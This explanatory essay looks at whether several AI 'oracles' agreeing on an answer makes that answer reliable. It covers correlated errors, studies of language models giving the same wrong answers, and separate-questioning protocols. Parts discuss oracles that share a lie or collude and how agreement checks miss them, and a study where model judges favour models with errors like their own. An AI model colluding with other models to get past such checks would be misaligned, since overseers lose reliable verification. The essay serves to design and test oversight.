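Very rare faults can matter too. Computers often test whether a large number is prime with a method that accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After k independent repetitions, the chance of accepting a non-prime is at most 4⁻ᵏ. But Gunn and colleagues estimated a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that, over a month, a stray memory error will change the program so that it accepts every number. After about 21 repetitions, this risk is larger than the risk from the method, and further repetitions barely help. When the test is repeated enough to meet a standard security target, the true risk is about 2⁸⁰ times the risk calculated without memory errors.

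Common causes are also easy to overlook. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, a 2026 case study, describes software that processed a catalogue of satellites and had two supposedly independent checks. Both imported the same constants, so they always agreed on what a status code meant, even when the meaning was wrong. The errors were found only because the results looked thin and prompted a second pass over the data. The checks that found them used the catalogue's own documentation rather than comparing the two calculations.

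### Some questions are harder than others

Oracles can have correlated errors even without a shared source such as a faulty handbook, because some questions are hard for all of them. Engineers met this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer takes a vote on the results. They hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they almost never do.

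Their model applies equally well to oracles. Imagine all the oracles that the builders might have produced by a given method, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would answer question x wrongly. This is the difficulty of the question. If the builders choose two of these oracles independently, both are wrong about x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all questions gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

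The first term on the right is what the joint error rate would be if the errors were independent. The true rate exceeds it by the variance of the difficulty across questions, so the errors are independent only if every question is equally hard.

Suppose 80 per cent of bridges are easy, and each oracle is wrong on 2.5 per cent of them. The other 20 per cent are hard, and each oracle is wrong on 40 per cent of those. Each oracle is then wrong on 10 per cent of bridges overall. The variance of the error rate across bridges is 0.0225, so two oracles are both wrong on 3.25 per cent of bridges, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, even though the builders chose the oracles independently and neither influenced the other. Three oracles are all wrong on about 1.3 per cent of bridges, almost 13 times the rate for independent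 errors.

One oracle's mistake is evidence that the question was hard. If A is wrong about a bridge, there is an 80 per cent chance that the bridge was one of the hard ones, and B's chance of being wrong rises from 10 to 32.5 per cent. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail. In the worst case, every set of conditions stops either both pumps or neither, so the second pump adds no protection.

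When failures are rare, programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58 per cent of the demands it receives. Two independently chosen programs fail together on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times what independence predicts. Experiments have also found excess joint failures. For example, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 among AI-written programs, where independence predicted 115.

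Adding programs usually helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion by majority vote would take 17 programs, compared with five if errors were independent. Adding programs can also make a majority vote worse. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger group is more likely to get that input wrong. In another example, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added.

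### Different methods can have different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same method produced all the programs, so that what was hard for one was hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams deliberately build by different methods. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the difficulties of a question for the two methods, the probability that both oracles are wrong is

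(average of θA)(average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the questions that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two oracles are then wrong together less often than independent ones would be.

For example, suppose half of all bridges are steel and half are concrete. Method A produces oracles that misjudge 18 per cent of steel bridges and 2 per cent of concrete ones. Method B produces oracles with these error rates reversed. Every oracle misjudges 10 per cent of bridges overall.

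| Pair of oracles | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Both built by method A | 1.64% | 98.0% |
| Independent errors | 1% | 98.8% |
| One built by each method | 0.36% | 99.6% |

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Measuring it would require many programs built by each method. But mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. If pairs built by one method have the same joint error rate as pairs built by the other, a mixed pair can't have a higher rate and will usually have a lower one. A much less accurate second method could still make the mixed pair worse than two oracles built by the better method.

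These results apply better to the agreement filter than to a majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues mainly discuss a nuclear reactor safety system in which either of two programs can shut the reactor down. The system fails only if both programs fail, just as the filter shows a false "safe" only if every oracle reports it. For such systems, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, it is best to spread the available methods as evenly as possible among the programs. With five programs and three methods, two programs should use the first method, two the second and one the third. There is no such general result for a majority vote among three programs, and mixing methods can make that system worse.

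Bostrom's oracles have "slightly different" code and information. This setup is probably closer to Eckhardt and Lee's model than to Littlewood and Miller's, and may be worse than either, because both models assume that the builders create each oracle independently. Three variants of one finished design would share the original's mistakes, and the same questions would be hard for all of them.

### Pairwise correlations are not enough

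The oracles' error rates and the correlation between each pair's errors are enough to determine how often two oracles are both wrong, but not how often three or more are all wrong.

Suppose three oracles are each wrong half the time, and no pair has correlated errors. All of the following are possible for yes-or-no questions:

| Pattern of errors | All three wrong | All three right | Unanimous answers that are right |
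|---|---|---|---|
| Either all three are wrong or exactly one is | 25% | 0% | none |
| Fully independent errors | 12.5% | 12.5% | half |
| Either all three are right or exactly one is | 0% | 25% | all |

The first and last rows each cover four equally likely cases. In the first row, either all three oracles are wrong, or only A, only B or only C is wrong. Each oracle is therefore wrong in two of the four cases, and any two are wrong together in one, just as if their errors were independent. The last row swaps right and wrong. Engineers who looked only at individual accuracy and pairwise correlation could not tell the three groups apart, even though a unanimous answer is always wrong in the first and always right in the last.

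These are extreme examples, but the problem also arises with realistic error rates. The group with easy and hard bridges had an error rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.25, and a group with a common cause of error can have the same figures. This happens if all its oracles are wrong together on about 2.7 per cent of bridges, and each is independently wrong on about 7.5 per cent of the rest.

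| Number of oracles | All wrong: easy and hard bridges | All wrong: common cause | Unanimous answers right: easy and hard bridges | Unanimous answers right: common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25% | 3.25% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 2.7% | 99.997% | 94.3% |

With two oracles, the all-wrong rate is the same in both groups. With ten, it is more than a thousand times higher in the group with the common cause. Adding oracles helps with hard questions as long as each oracle has a reasonable chance of getting them right, but it doesn't help when a common cause misleads all of them.

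*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes this argument about groups of language models, for which researchers often report the average pairwise correlation. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted in 1985 that a single correlation number could describe how programs fail together. The all-wrong rate also limits how well any method of choosing among the models' answers can do. If all the models are wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions, no vote or other selection rule can be right more than 95 per cent of the time, because none of the answers to those questions is right.

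The engineers should therefore measure the all-wrong rate directly, using questions whose answers they know. This takes many questions when the rate is low. If they ask 300 questions and at least one oracle is right every time, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the all-wrong rate is below about 1 per cent. That limit applies only to questions like the ones they tested, so it may not hold for the questions that matter most, whose answers nobody knows yet.

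### How many independent votes is a group worth?

A common way to summarise correlated errors is to ask how many independent oracles would be as informative as the group. Suppose n oracles each estimate a bridge's load limit. Their errors all have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The error of their average estimate then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but the first part remains. The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

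n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A group of oracles counts as at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.25, three oracles count as 2 independent ones, ten as 3.1 and a hundred as 3.9, and the limit is 4. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that nine leading language models acting as judges counted as only about two independent votes, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.44.

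The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces error, but it can be misleading about how reliable a unanimous answer is. Ten oracles with a correlation of 0.25 are worth 3.1 independent votes whether the correlation comes from hard questions or from a common cause. But in the examples above, their unanimous answer is wrong about 3 times in 100,000 when the correlation comes from hard questions, and almost 6 times in 100 when it comes from a common cause.

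## How often do AI models agree on the same wrong answer, and do more different models help?

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of whether people working separately make different mistakes, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities had separately written 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and students who had worked separately had made equivalent logical errors.

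Researchers can now do the same with language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same public sets of questions.

### How often do two models give the same wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

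| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the share of all agreed answers that are wrong can be much lower than 60 per cent. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and both are wrong on 10 per cent. If their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, they agree on a wrong answer for 6 per cent of questions and on the right one for 70 per cent, so about 92 per cent of their agreed answers are right.

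The Hugging Face result also shows that offering more answer options helps, but far less than we would expect from their number. Most of its questions had nine wrong options, but a rate of 42 per cent would result if errors were spread evenly over only two or three.

Models also make similar errors on tasks that aren't multiple choice. Kim and colleagues rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, had 20 models do the same, and treated differences from their own ratings as errors. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65, although such ratings are partly a matter of taste.

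More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 percentage points more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group.

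Accurate models often agree because they are often right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divided the remainder by its maximum possible value. The resulting similarity score still rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

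Agreement between better models can still be more trustworthy, even when a larger share of their errors match. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 30 per cent of questions, are both wrong on 15 per cent, and give the same wrong answer on half of those. Two strong models are each wrong on 8 per cent, are both wrong on 4 per cent, and give the same wrong answer on four-fifths of those. An agreed answer is right 88 per cent of the time with the weak pair and 96 per cent with the strong pair. But as models improve, a second opinion catches a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. In this example, the second weak model catches 75 per cent of the first one's errors, and the second strong model catches only 60 per cent.

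### How reliable is a unanimous group?

Tieman and Markou came close to testing the agreement filter itself in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026). They used the answers that 38 models had given to ten sets of questions, ranging from school arithmetic to expert-level academic problems. They formed groups of five models and showed an answer only if at least three, at least four or all five members gave it. The table gives the results per 100 questions for 200 groups chosen because their members differed most.

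| Members who must agree | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of shown answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 | 86% |
| Four | 50.7 | 5.0 | 44.3 | 91% |
| Five | 28.0 | 1.4 | 70.6 | 95% |

Requiring unanimity removed most of the wrong answers, but also most of the right ones. The best member of each group, chosen on separate questions, was right 84.7% of the time by itself. In a majority vote, weak members can outvote a strong one. A unanimity requirement prevents this, but it lets any weak member block the strong member's answer by disagreeing.

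These averages combine subjects with very different results. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a majority (at least three of the five models) agreed on the right answer to 71.1% of questions and on a wrong answer to 0.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, a majority was right on 11.2% and wrong on 42.7%. So when a majority agreed on an answer in this exam, it was wrong about four times in five.

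*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) found more errors in unanimous answers. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99 per cent of the items they agreed on. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item, and on 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong label. Often they marked a contradiction where most people saw none.

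The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. On two similar sets of items, they were worth 2.3 and 2.5. The panel was about as accurate as its best member on the first set, but 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate on the other two. Weighting the models by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable judges, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

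Kohli's figures may be worse than we should expect on clear factual questions. A third of the items were the ones people disagreed on most, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes a minority reading. The models were also fairly old, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Chen's study of June 2026 tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, though with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3 per cent.

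A simpler version of that prediction was accurate for two models but became steadily less accurate as Chen added more. We would expect this if some problems mislead every model for the same reason.

The rate depended heavily on the form of the question.

| Task | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, written answer | 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder mathematics, written answer | 298 | 4.4% |
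| Competitive programming | 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 130 | 0% |
| Graduate-level science, written answer | 79 | 12.7% |

The last two rows use questions from the same science test. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer without guessing.

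For written answers, the rate at which all models are wrong is an upper limit on how often an agreement filter shows a false answer, because the models may give different wrong answers, and the filter then shows nothing. Chen didn't measure how much lower the true rate is.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies makes their errors a little more varied. Kim and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a basic architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face.

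Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly known connection, yet when both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

Chen compared 15 models from nine providers. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

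In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues asked whether lower correlation leads to fewer shared errors. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims. They took each model's verdict from its answer and from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a claim as true.

With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while that share rose slightly from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the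 same family.

Two models will share some errors by chance even if their errors are uncorrelated. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time by chance. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8 per cent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings it down only to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the similar models and cutting each one's error rate from 20 to about 17 per cent would give the same improvement.

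When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' answers so that the models accepted claims as often as the probes did, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for pairs of probes. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

Some of the most recent models tested also agree with one another more than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons and asked why each student had gone wrong. The possible labels included uncertainty, a slip in procedure and a gap in understanding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60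 with the human labels. The models tended to choose gaps in understanding too often.

The human labels were disputable, since the two trained raters agreed at only 0.59 before they discussed their differences. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a defensible reading that the models shared. All three models also received the same instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have helped them agree.

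Similar errors make one model a less reliable checker of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Even a checker from another company may not be independent, because it may make mistakes similar to those of the model it checks.

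### Checking a claim against its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asked each model about the two separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

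Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true claim, so the check catches the error. In the other four, they both reject the true claim, and the check misses the error because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

In the tests, the check caught 71 to 98 per cent of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the set of claims. This was partly because the models tended to say yes, which made them more likely to accept both claims in a pair. After correcting for that tendency, the check caught 30 to 78 per cent. For the probes, which had learned from both claims in each pair, the range was 5 to 77 per cent.

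The check therefore works worst on consistent models, which are the ones engineers would most like to use. If an error in a handbook leads every oracle to conclude that a bridge is safe, they will all accept "the bridge is safe" and reject "the bridge is unsafe". Oracles that had agreed to lie could give the same answers. Gorbett and colleagues proved that the answers alone can't reveal any more shared errors without further assumptions, because the questioner would see the same answers whichever claim were true.

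The two claims must also be written so that exactly one is true. "The bridge will last eighty years" and "the bridge will collapse within forty" could both be false. A badly written pair could also both be true, and then accepting both would not be an error.

A trained classifier can find some of the errors that the check misses. Gorbett and colleagues trained one on the internal activity of both models, using claims already known to be true or false. Of the tenth of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious, 31 to 48 per cent were false, compared with 5 to 18 per cent of a random selection. It did much worse on kinds of claims it hadn't seen before. Using both models' activity worked no better than using one model's, and probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better than both.

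### When does a mixed group help?

Mixed groups do best when their members are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from a mixed group of models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model alone, on questions that a program could mark. The correlation between errors was 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. The mixed group was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing up the samples, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

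Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, without selecting for accuracy. Majority votes did worse than each group's best member, by an average of 10 points on the harder questions and 2 on the easier ones.

When some models are more accurate than others, weighting their votes can help. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, tested seven older models on 555 four-option questions from eight subject areas. On 99.8 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. The most common answer was right on 88.6 per cent, while the best single model was right on 95.3 per cent. Weighting each model's vote by its record in the subject raised the group's accuracy to 96.2 per cent, slightly above the best model's.

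Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to decide which of three small models to trust. It used features such as how similar the answers were in meaning, how sound the reasoning seemed and how well each model usually did. On questions about school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, the program beat the best of the three models by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1. Similarity between the answers was the most useful feature. So agreement does help indicate which answers are right, but the program needed about 3,200 questions with known answers to learn how to use it.

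Tieman and Markou chose varied groups of models without using known answers. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and ran each pair's responses through a file compressor. Compressors save space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they used the remaining difference to measure how differently two models write.

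Models whose writing differed more gave the same wrong answer less often, although the relationship was modest. Once the researchers controlled for these writing differences, differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors. Under a majority vote, the most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. When all the models had to agree, the figures were 1.4 and 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring unanimity already blocks most errors, so there are few left for variety to prevent.

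Differences between models also help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, in 12 pairings across 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

### What does "slightly different" mean in practice?

Bostrom's oracles have "slightly different" code and information, which could mean anything from two samples of one model to two systems built by rival companies.

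The smallest possible change is to ask the same model again, which can produce a different answer because most language models choose their words partly at random. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, published in July 2026, Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected by asking a model each question 50 times. The models were GPT-4.1, released in 2025, and two smaller versions of it. The questions came from AIME and from a graduate-level science test with four options per question.

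The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. This held in all twelve comparisons, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. They were higher on AIME, where a model is unlikely to repeat a wrong number by chance.

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on 77 per cent of the science questions, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. One of the smaller versions was about as accurate overall but less consistent. When students asked it to reason step by step, 28 per cent of its highly consistent answers were wrong. Part of the consistency came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions.

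The students wrote their own prompts, so the study also gives some evidence about whether rewording a question helps. On 28 per cent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried it. But only two or three students tested each question on average, so other wordings might have worked.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026) compares resampling one model with switching models, using small models' rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different ones. Thirty estimates from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty from different models about 1.7. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

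The table collects these findings. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures show only roughly how much each kind of change helps.

| What differs between the oracles | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a new sample | Error correlation of 0.80 in Chen's test and 0.91 for rough estimates |
| The prompt | Ding found that consistent errors often survived a change of wording |
| Further training of related models | Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time in the study by Kim and colleagues |
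| The provider or family | Error correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 in Chen, 0.26 to 0.35 in Gorbett and colleagues and 0.59 for rough estimates |
| The documents they rely on | None of these studies measured it |

There is little evidence on the effect of further training. The two Llama models in the table are from the same family, and one can also process images, but a single pair isn't enough to tell what other kinds of retraining would do. Changing the provider makes a clearer difference than resampling but still leaves a substantial correlation.

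The newest models named in these studies, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, date from before September 2026. Later models probably make fewer mistakes, but the trend that Kim and Goel found suggests that the mistakes that remain may be more alike. Greater ability didn't remove the problem in Cohn and colleagues' tutoring study. Gemini 3.6 Flash, on its longest reasoning setting, agreed with the human labels no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash had.

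The lack of evidence about documents matters because a different "information base" is half of Bostrom's proposal. Two models from rival companies may both repeat a wrong figure from the same handbook, while two copies of one model might disagree if each had a separate inspection report. Engineers can control which reports an oracle reads much more easily than how a company trains it, so an experiment that varies the documents would be useful.

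## Can better questions expose shared errors and agreed lies?

The agreement filter asks every oracle the same single question, so they can all give the same false answer if they rely on the same faulty handbook or are tempted by the same lie. The engineers can make this less likely by asking several questions whose answers must be consistent with one another. Gorbett and colleagues used the simplest version of this method, asking models about a claim and its opposite.

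### Rewording and repeating a question

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models cope with small changes to easy questions. They wrote 136 families of four similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. Within a family, they changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, but kept the difficulty the same. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

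On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86 per cent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 98 to 92 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91 to 63 per cent.

About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Repeating a question would not expose these errors, but rewording it often would. When one of the twelve best models failed somewhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. But different models tended to fail on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three questions produced 11 failures in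 total.

For that family, asking one oracle all four questions would have revealed more than asking 18 oracles the bad question. Engineers limited to twelve answers may therefore do better to ask three oracles four versions of a question than to ask twelve oracles one version.

These results may overstate how well rewording works. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail in earlier tests, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Ding found that GPT-4.1's consistent errors on hard science questions often persisted after rewording. A slip such as miscounting mugs may not recur with a new picture, but a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it however the engineers phrase the question.

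The engineers also need to know how the answers should be related. They could ask for the bridge's load limit in tonnes and then in pounds, but a consistent error or lie would pass this test, just as it would if they asked about a claim and its opposite.

### Questioning two oracles separately

Police question suspects in separate rooms because two people who have agreed on a story may not have agreed on every detail. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) formalized a similar idea in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. In their model, several provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a much weaker checker that a claim is true. The checker can make random choices and sends each prover different questions. The provers may plan together beforehand, but during questioning they can't communicate or see one another's questions.

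Suppose a road authority must decide which of ten million bridge parts to replace this year. It has a long list of conditions, each involving three parts. One might be "replace at least one of parts 12, 40 and 77", and another "keep at least one of parts 12, 58 and 301". Oracles A and B claim that some plan meets every condition, but every possible plan breaks at least 10 per cent of them.

If the engineers ask both oracles whether such a plan exists, both report "yes" and the agreement filter shows a false answer. Instead, the engineers can question them in rounds:

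1. They pick a condition at random and ask A which of its three parts the plan replaces.
2. They pick one of those three parts at random and ask B whether the plan replaces it.
3. They accept the round if A's answers meet the condition and B's answer matches what A said about that part.

Because the claim is false, the two oracles fail each round with probability at least 1/30, whatever they agreed beforehand. If it were true, they could pass every round by using the same good plan.

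To prove this, suppose first that the oracles don't use chance. B sees only the name of one part, so its possible answers, taken together, form a complete plan. That plan breaks at least 10 per cent of the conditions, so the engineers pick a broken condition with probability at least 1/10. If A's answers also break that condition, the round fails at once. If A's answers meet it, they must differ from B's plan on at least one of the three parts, because B's plan doesn't meet it. The engineers ask B about that part with probability at least 1/3, so the chance of failure is at least 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/30.

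If the oracles choose among several schemes at random, each scheme fails with probability at least 1/30, so the mixture does too. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because the oracles fail exactly one round in 30 on average if B's plan breaks exactly 10 per cent of the conditions and A changes its answer about just one part of each broken condition.

Over 100 rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or 3.4 per cent. Over 204 rounds, that limit falls to 0.1 per cent. For 100 rounds, the engineers need only 400 answers about individual parts, whereas checking a complete plan would mean reading ten million entries.

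The proof holds no matter why the oracles are wrong. They may share an error, want to tell the same lie or be exact copies of each other. Even a copy of A couldn't be sure of matching A's answers without knowing which condition A had received.

### What the protocol needs

The oracles must not communicate during a round. If A could tell B which condition it had been given, B could match A's answers every time. Even the timing of messages could carry information. Babai, Fortnow and Lund exclude timing signals from their model in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991), and note that a fixed timetable for all messages would prevent them.

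Talking between rounds doesn't weaken the bound, because it holds in every round whatever happened earlier. But the engineers must finish one round before starting the next. If they sent B all 100 questions at once, its answer about one part could depend on which other parts were on the list, and the proof would no longer apply as it stands.

Even honest oracles will contradict each other if there are several good plans and A uses one while B uses another. They can avoid this by agreeing on a plan beforehand, which this protocol allows but Bostrom's barriers would prevent. Alternatively, the engineers can ask about the good plan that comes first alphabetically, which each oracle can work out alone if it is capable enough.

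The protocol also needs every plan to break many conditions when a claim is false. If the best plan broke only one condition in a million, the oracles could pass nearly every round. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, gives an efficient way to rewrite any such list of conditions so that, if no plan meets all the original ones, every plan breaks at least a fixed share of the new ones.

Babai and colleagues used a related method that represents a table of answers as a polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree in at most d places. Changing a single answer therefore changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so a check at a random place will probably find a difference.

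With this method, they proved that two separated provers can convince a weak checker of any true claim in a class called NEXP. Proofs of these claims can be exponentially longer than the claims themselves, too long for anyone to read. The checker's work grows only as a fixed power of the claim's length, and it almost always rejects false claims, however powerful the provers are. With a single prover, the same kind of checker can verify only the claims in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

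A second prover helps because it stops the first from adapting its answers to earlier questions. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that two provers are always enough, and Babai and colleagues give a simple argument for this. The checker asks A all its questions, then picks one at random and puts it to B. B sees only that question, so its possible answers form a fixed table of one answer per question. A can adapt its answers only by departing from this table. If it does so on even one of 50 questions, the checker notices at least 2 per cent of the time, and can repeat the process until the risk of missing a departure is small.

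Randomness is also essential. Without it, provers could prepare for the exact questions, and having several of them would add nothing.

Few questions about the world fit this scheme. In the example, the conditions rule out every false plan, so no consistent lie exists. But a false story about a bridge can be consistent. If the handbook overstates the strength of the steel, both oracles can answer any number of linked questions about stresses, safety margins and load limits without contradicting each other. The method can show that a load limit follows from the assumed strength of the steel, but somebody has to test a piece of the steel to learn its actual strength.

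### Settling a disagreement

When oracles disagree about a computation, the engineers can do more than withhold an answer. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) studies refereed delegation, in which a client with little computing power gives the same computation to two or more servers and always gets the right result if at least one of them is honest.

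One method is to narrow the disagreement to a single step. Suppose A and B each simulate eighty years of traffic on the bridge, in about a billion steps, and A predicts that it survives while B predicts that it cracks. The engineers ask both for a short code that identifies the state of the simulation halfway through. If the codes match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The engineers then ask about the middle of the half where it began, and keep halving in this way. After 30 halvings they reach one step where the oracles agree on the state before it but not on the state after. The engineers carry out that step themselves to see which oracle is wrong.

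The same search works with more than two oracles, because the engineers can eliminate one at each disagreement. If nineteen oracles agree on a false result and one ran the simulation correctly, the engineers eliminate the nineteen and keep the one. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype called Quin, which handles ordinary Windows programs and ran efficiently on live cloud servers.

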